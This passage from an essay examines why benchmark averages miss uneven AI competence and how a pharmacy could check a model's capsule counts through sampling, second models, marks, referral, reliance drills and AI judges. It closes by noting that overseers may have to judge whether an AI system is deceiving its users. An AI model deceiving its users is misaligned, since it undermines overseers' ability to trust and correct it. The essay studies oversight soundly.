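BabyVision shows how much those conditions can matter. Imagine that it measured a dangerous skill, and that regulators required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 70%. Kimi K3 would have escaped them with 55% on the original pictures, but not with 74% on the resized ones. Reasoning effort made a similar difference. With resizing and zooming, Kimi K3 scored 58% at low effort and 81% at the highest. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, includes such conditions in the definition of a score.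 In simplified form,

score = f(ability; benchmark version, prompting method, computing budget, grader) + error

A change in the score can come from any of these, even if the model's ability stays the same.

An average also doesn't show how consistent a model is. Suppose two models both score 60%. One always gets the same 60% of tasks right and always fails the rest. The other has a 60% chance on every task, each time it tries:

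| Tasks solved in three attempts | Always the same 60% | 60% chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| At least once | 60% | 94% |
| All three times | 60% | 22% |

The upper row matters more for a dangerous task, because someone who wants to do harm can keep trying, while the lower row matters more for counting stock. Artificial Analysis found differences of this kind when it ran its 161 scientific image questions three times with each model. The models got fairly similar numbers of questions right at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. Gemini 4 Carbon was right all three times on 103 questions and GPT-6 Astra on 101.

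### The case for overall scores

Overall scores are of some use because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Across the 12 models in the published BabyVision results, scores for counting copies of a pattern have a correlation of 0.86 with scores on the separate pattern-recognition questions. Without Gemini 3 Pro, which was far ahead of the others at counting, the correlation is still 0.83. In Moonshot AI's tests of five models with Python, BabyVision scores have a correlation of 0.88 with scores on MathVision's competition mathematics problems. Five models are very few, but the result suggests that even childlike visual tasks and advanced mathematics improve together.

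Epoch AI, a research group, relies on this kind of regularity in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. For example, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 156.3.

The simplest theory behind such an index gives each model one ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, d:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

The parameter a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. An evaluator who has estimated a model's ability, θ, from some tasks can then predict its results on others. Costa notes that CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, has used statistical models of this type, giving every system the same tools and computing budget.

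Kimi K3 had a higher average score than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but Qwen was 7 points ahead on CountQA and 16 points ahead on the altered pictures. These results don't fit the idea that a single ability determines performance, because the abler model would then be at least as likely to succeed on every task. The CountQA scores look as if they come from about 400 questions, so chance might explain some of the 7-point lead, but it is very unlikely to explain the 16-point lead.

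A strong correlation also predicts only how models will rank, so the top model may still not do well enough. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score of the 12 models on both counting copies of a pattern and counting stacked blocks, as we would expect if both tasks drew on a general ability. But it got 61% of the pattern questions right and only 20% of the block questions. An evaluator deciding whether to trust it to count boxes in a warehouse needs to know its score on stacked blocks rather than its rank among models.

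#### Predicting from what a task demands

An evaluator can instead describe each task by what makes it hard, and measure how well a model copes with each of those demands. For counting, these demands might include the number of objects, how much they overlap and whether the right answer is unexpected. On the strips that Zhan and colleagues used, for example, the number of objects per visual token predicted almost perfectly whether Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would count correctly, whereas its overall score would have given the same prediction for every strip. This worked for one model on very plain pictures, but counting objects in a photograph of a market stall involves several demands at once.

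Costa's audit of the public record on AI progress supports using several measures. It identifies 16 approaches to measurement, including profiles of separate abilities, and concludes that none provides a single number that could replace the others. Of the audit's 71 quantitative results, 52 came from one programme, run by the evaluation group METR. Results that share tasks and methods can also share errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. The audit covers a selection of 62 AI systems, not every published result.

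#### How quickly weak spots change

Defenders of overall scores can also point out that particular weaknesses may not last. In 2025, the best score on CountQA was 42.9%. In the November 2026 tests, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 77.3% without tools. The newer score may come from only some of the questions, which would make the comparison inexact, but that is unlikely to explain a 34-point gap.

A 2025 claim that models can't count crowded objects would have been badly out of date a year later, which is a good reason not to build long-term rules around a particular weakness. But the overall score can't replace a counting test, because Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next improved on the 2025 result by very different amounts.

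### How training could produce uneven ability

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) examines how a system can have a very low average error and still fail badly in particular cases. It uses tiny networks and an artificial task so that the right answer is known exactly for every input.

The network receives a series of boards. Each board has five slots, and four weights go into them. A board is "low", "neutral" or "high" depending only on the total weight in slot 1, and the network has to predict how likely each type is to come next. The right prediction depends on a switch that is hidden from the network. A high board turns the switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged.

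| Switch | Low next | Neutral next | High next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| On | 25% | 25% | 50% |

To predict well, the network has to work out the type of each board and remember the most recent one that wasn't neutral.

On ordinary series, the trained networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set for passing. Tsiokos then built harder series, in which up to eight neutral boards followed a low or high one. In the worst cases, the predictions were about as wrong as if the network had the switch in the wrong position.

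Probes showed that the networks had learned one total much better than the others. A probe could read the total for slot 1 with 97% to 98% accuracy, but it could read the totals for the other four slots with only 5% to 10% accuracy. Training had never required those totals. Even for slot 1, the networks made most of their mistakes about a board's type near the cut-off points, where a small error in the total changes the answer.

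Tsiokos also gave some networks the exact totals. The networks were wrong on at most two of the 24,435 possible boards when each possible total had its own input, but on between 10 and 317 when the totals were given as ordinary numbers. These errors despite exact totals fit the evidence from vision-language models that a correct count can be readable inside a model that gives a wrong answer.

A vision-language model might likewise learn to register number only as precisely as its training questions require. If it can answer most of them by recognising a dog, training does little to make it learn to count the dog's legs. The experiment shows that training can produce this pattern, but not that it does so in vision-language models. The networks had only a few dozen units and were never given an image, and Tsiokos leaves tests of larger systems to future work.

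The result is more directly useful as a warning about testing. Tsiokos averaged the networks' error over 60,000 points in ordinary series, and the networks passed easily. Their worst failures appeared in 576 series that Tsiokos had built to look for them.

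## How can people check a model whose competence is uneven?

Someone who uses a model for a single job can test it on that job instead of guessing from how well it reads charts. Suppose a hospital pharmacy photographs the part-used blister packs its wards return. A vision-language model counts the intact capsules in each photograph, and a pharmacist signs off the count before the pack goes back into stock. Roboflow's benchmark includes a similar photograph, with 22 capsules, but one photograph can't show how well a model will count the capsules in this pharmacy's packs.

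### Testing on the pharmacy's own packs

The pharmacy can take a random sample of returned packs, count the capsules by hand and compare the results with the model's. If the model makes no mistakes on n packs, a rule of thumb called the rule of three gives an upper limit for its error rate, with 95% confidence:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

If a model gets 300 packs right without a mistake, the upper limit on its error rate is about 1%. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would get 300 in a row right only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), and a worse model would do so less often.

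Mistakes in the test raise the limit to about 1.6% after one mistake in 300 packs, 2.1% after two and 3.5% after five. Even a good model that is wrong once in 1,000 packs has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 300. But the pharmacy shouldn't keep repeating the test until the model passes, because a bad model would eventually pass by luck.

The 300 packs have to be independent and representative. Photographing 30 packs ten times each doesn't give 300 independent results, and new packs aren't representative if the wards return crumpled ones. A random sample can also miss rare types of pack. If one brand makes up 0.5% of returns, there is a 22% chance that none of the 300 packs will be that brand, so the model could miscount it every time without the test showing it. The pharmacy should therefore also deliberately test difficult packs, such as those with glare on the foil, crushed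 capsules or only one empty pocket, and report those results separately.

The hand counts need checking too. For *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) paid people to count objects in 3,088 AI-generated pictures by clicking on each one. In crowded pictures, the first two people agreed only 50% to 82% of the time, so a third person settled the disagreements. Capsules in rows are much easier to count, and the pharmacy can open a pack if two people disagree.

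The result stops applying when the packs or the model change. Even the software around the model can change its verdicts, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*. They gave a Qwen model some labelled examples, then asked it to check the number of objects in 228 generated pictures. With the same model, pictures and wording, the verdicts matched a person's for 93% to 94% of the pictures when each example image came next to its label, but for only 77% when the software put all the example images before the text.

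### Comparing checks by what they catch

At an error rate of 1%, ten of every 1,000 packs would still have the wrong count. The pharmacy could look for these in several ways:

| Check | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second vision-language model | Slips that only one model makes | Mistakes that both models make |
| A specialised counter | Skipped or repeated capsules | Crushed capsules and unusable photographs |
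| Marks that a person inspects | Capsules with no mark or two marks | Anything the person overlooks |
| Referral of uncertain counts | Mistakes the model is unsure about | Confident mistakes |

#### A second model

A second model helps check the first only to the extent that their errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

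Suppose the pharmacy uses two models that each miscount 50 of 1,000 packs. The next table uses the 60% figure for how often they give the same wrong number when both are wrong. The other numbers are invented.

| | Errors fall independently | Half of each model's errors are on the same packs |
|---|---|---|
| Packs both models miscount | 2.5 | 25 |
| Packs on which they agree on a wrong number | 1.5 | 15 |
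| First model's errors that the comparison reveals | 48.5 | 35 |

Taking a vote among more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. So on about nine in ten of the questions the vote got wrong, a model that disagreed with the majority was right. The pharmacy would do better to have a person check the packs on which models disagree than to accept the most common answer.

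All of these studies used text questions. Two models' counts might match less often, because a model can give any number instead of choosing from four options. But near misses are common in counting, and two models that each overlook the same half-hidden capsule will both answer 21. Shi and colleagues' screen-clicking tests suggest that a second model can still be worth having.

#### A specialised counter

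A detector trained on the pharmacy's packs is likely to make different mistakes from a vision-language model. Capsules also suit a detector well because they are regular in shape. Li and colleagues trained a detector to find parts of objects, such as drawer fronts and power sockets, and it gave the right count for 95% of the pictures that people considered countable.

A second detector, for phones, chairs and traffic lights, was right on 87% of the countable pictures but couldn't identify which pictures to reject. The share of traffic-light pictures it passed was 42 percentage points higher than the share people passed. A capsule detector could have the same weakness. It might count 22 capsules correctly without flagging that one is crushed or that glare hides part of the pack.

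#### Marks on the photograph

The model could also put a numbered mark on each capsule. The pharmacist could then look for a capsule with no mark, which is easier than working out what went wrong from the number 21 alone.

Marking may also prevent some very large errors. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) compared models that state a number with image generators that mark the objects on a copy of the photograph. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which stated a number, had the smallest average error, 4.4 objects, compared with 8.6 for GPT-Image-2, which used marks. But GPT-Image-2 had a lower root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, at 15.6 compared with 19.9 for the best model that stated a number.

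The best evidence that marks help people comes from a Siemens electronics factory. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, had factory workers inspect 200 product images each for defects. Every worker saw an AI's quality score. For half of the experiment's two-way comparison, the images also had a heatmap, which highlighted where the AI suspected a defect. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on defective products and on faultless ones:

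| | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95.6% | 82.2% |
| Person with the AI's score | 88.6% | 79.1% |
| Person with the score and a heatmap | 96.3% | 83.8% |
| Wrong AI results overruled, score only | 86.4% | 57.7% |
| Wrong AI results overruled, with a heatmap | 96.9% | 50.8% |

The factory workers were no slower with heatmaps. The right-hand column is from a second experiment, in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Heatmaps improved their accuracy too, but mainly because the radiologists accepted more of the AI's correct results, while overruling slightly fewer of its mistakes than they did without heatmaps.

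One possible reason for the difference is that a factory worker can compare the highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless product, whereas a shadow on an X-ray may remain ambiguous. Checking a mark on a capsule is more like the factory task. The pharmacist should do it personally, because coding agents have missed obvious mistakes when inspecting pictures of their own work.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

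If the pharmacist can't inspect every pack, the model could refer the ones where its confidence is low. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of referral in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using an AI that checked facts in 1,918 sentences. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority answer of several people was right 80.6%. When people judged only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, the combined accuracy was 89.3%.

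Referral worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and because people did better than the AI on those 280 sentences (71.3% against 60.5%). Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the AI's search results and quotations. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence as well led them to rely on the AI too much. But as people became more practised, the search results stopped helping them, and the versions that included the AI's verdict made them less accurate.

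*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gain on a wider range of tasks, including science questions, long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time alone, and accuracy rose to 69.3% when some questions were referred to people. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect referral would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, which made it a poor guide to which questions to refer.

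Capsules easily meet one of the two conditions, since a careful person can count 22 of them almost without error. The other condition is harder to meet, because vision-language models are often confident about wrong counts. The pharmacy can use its test of 300 packs to measure whether the model's confidence falls when it is wrong, but one or two mistakes would be too few to show much.

### Automation bias

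A pharmacist who has seen a model count correctly hundreds of times may start to sign off its counts without looking. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

A model's bad advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates in front of them. The AI improved their performance overall, but its bad advice also turned correct first estimates into wrong ones, at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. On average, the AI's estimate influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

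*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was far larger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
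|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A training course may not stop people from accepting a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors worked on six invented cases after 20 hours of training in AI. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. According to NEJM Clinician, doctors given suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those given error-free ones. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the comparison doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

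However, people don't always defer to an AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who used an AI to review court rulings against defendants who hadn't responded. The reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt them. Jain and colleagues note that human-AI teams often do worse than one of the partners would alone, but are more likely to succeed when people are better than the AI at the task. A pharmacist checking an AI's capsule count should therefore be a favourable case, as long as they count the capsules themselves.

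#### When a better model makes the result worse

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show mathematically that a better AI can lower the performance of the person and AI together. This happens when people overestimate the AI and reduce their own effort by too much. An invented example shows how it could happen in the pharmacy:

errors that get through = model's error rate × share of errors the pharmacist misses

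If a model miscounts 5% of packs and a pharmacist misses 10% of its errors, 0.5% of packs end up with the wrong count. If a new model miscounts only 2% of packs, but the pharmacist now misses half of its errors, the figure doubles to 1%.

The pharmacy can measure how many errors the pharmacist misses. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing whether people notice mistakes in AI advice. For example, a colleague could change the model's count for 20 packs, see how many the pharmacist corrects, and restore the right numbers before the packs return to stock. The changes should resemble the model's real mistakes, because a count of 21 instead of 22 is much harder to notice than a count of 40.

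The pharmacy could also hide the model's count until the pharmacist has entered their own. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues suggests that deciding first can reduce over-reliance. But this removes most of the time saved by using the model, so the pharmacy might do it only for a random sample of packs.

### Models as judges of images

Developers of image generators have a similar checking problem. They may ask for a dresser with six drawers thousands of times, and often use a vision-language model to judge whether the pictures have six. The judge has to count the drawers itself, so it can make the same mistakes as any other model. (Roboflow's judge has an easier job, because it only compares a written answer with a known count.)

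Percentage agreement with people can make a judge look better than it is. For example, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, tested five image generators on difficult counting prompts, and human graders failed every picture. A judge that automatically failed everything would have matched them perfectly. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

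If people mark 95% of pictures as failures, a judge that marks every picture as a failure agrees with them on 95% of pictures but has a kappa of 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 as long as some pictures pass and others fail.

Li and colleagues tested five open models as judges, questioning each in four ways. The main test used 2,280 generated pictures of seven kinds of object, including chairs, traffic lights and clover leaflets. A picture passed if people could count the objects reliably and the number matched the request.

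| Judge | Pictures | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A second person | Sample of 280 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model | All 2,280 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 600 of clovers and traffic lights | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same 600 | 0.43 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 judged only the two hardest subjects, so the table doesn't show that they are worse judges than Qwen. Even so, they counted the leaflets correctly on only 60% and 57% of the countable clovers, although the prompts had asked for just three or four leaflets. Both models predate the large improvements in counting in late 2026.

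A judge can also get the overall pass rate right while passing the wrong pictures. One version of Google's Gemma 4 came within three percentage points of the human pass rate because its wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancelled out. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28.

Such errors can change which generator seems best. People passed 71% of the pictures from Z-Image and 67% of those from FLUX.2-dev, but a small Qwen model used as a judge ranked FLUX.2-dev higher with all four ways of asking. Traffic lights caused the reversal. People had rejected most of FLUX.2-dev's traffic-light pictures as unusable, often because one pole carried several lights, but the judge passed many of them. When the traffic-light pictures were excluded, people and the judge ranked the two generators in the same order.

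Other measurements of agreement vary:

- In *DifFRACT* (2026), an open Qwen model gave the same count as a person for 72% of 400 generated pictures, and was within one for 96%.
- In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 68.4% of 117 questions when asked directly, and on 91.5% when it had to ground its answer in evidence from the picture. The questions weren't specifically about counting.
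- In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 35 of 41 pictures that a detector-based grader had failed for having the wrong number of objects. No person settled the disagreement, so it doesn't show which grader was right.

Yue and Vance found that detectors miss many objects in densely crowded pictures. For one generator, a detector counted fewer objects in images prompted for 25 than in images prompted for 12, though people counted more.

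A slightly wrong count may be acceptable for a picture of a crowd, but the pharmacy needs the exact number. Before using a judge to approve counts, the pharmacy would have to measure how well the judge agrees with people on the pharmacy's own packs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As *Beyond Automation* explains, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the context and how independently the system acts. Overseers must be able to:

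- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret its output
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or interrupt the system

Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, says these people also need the technical means to adapt the system or switch it off.

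A tool that only counts returned stock probably isn't high-risk, but similar software in a medical device could be. If the pharmacy's tool were covered, a signature from someone who had no time to look at the packs would be hard to call effective oversight. *Beyond Automation* similarly argues that doctors can't supervise a system properly without enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence.

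The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's report that month, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### When there is nothing to count

The pharmacist can always settle a doubtful count by opening the pack. The test of 300 packs, the comparison of models and the planted errors all work only if someone can easily find the true number. Overseers often have to judge things they can't check this way, such as whether a long report leaves out something important or whether an AI system is deceiving its users.

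Xu and colleagues' experiments show that a method that helps people answer checkable questions can fail when they have to judge whether someone is being deceptive. GPT-5-mini split difficult questions into smaller ones, and people answered the parts the model was unsure about. This raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required searching, but it made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception. They think this is because the smaller questions were about what was said in the conversations, which didn't help people decide whether anyone was being deceptive.
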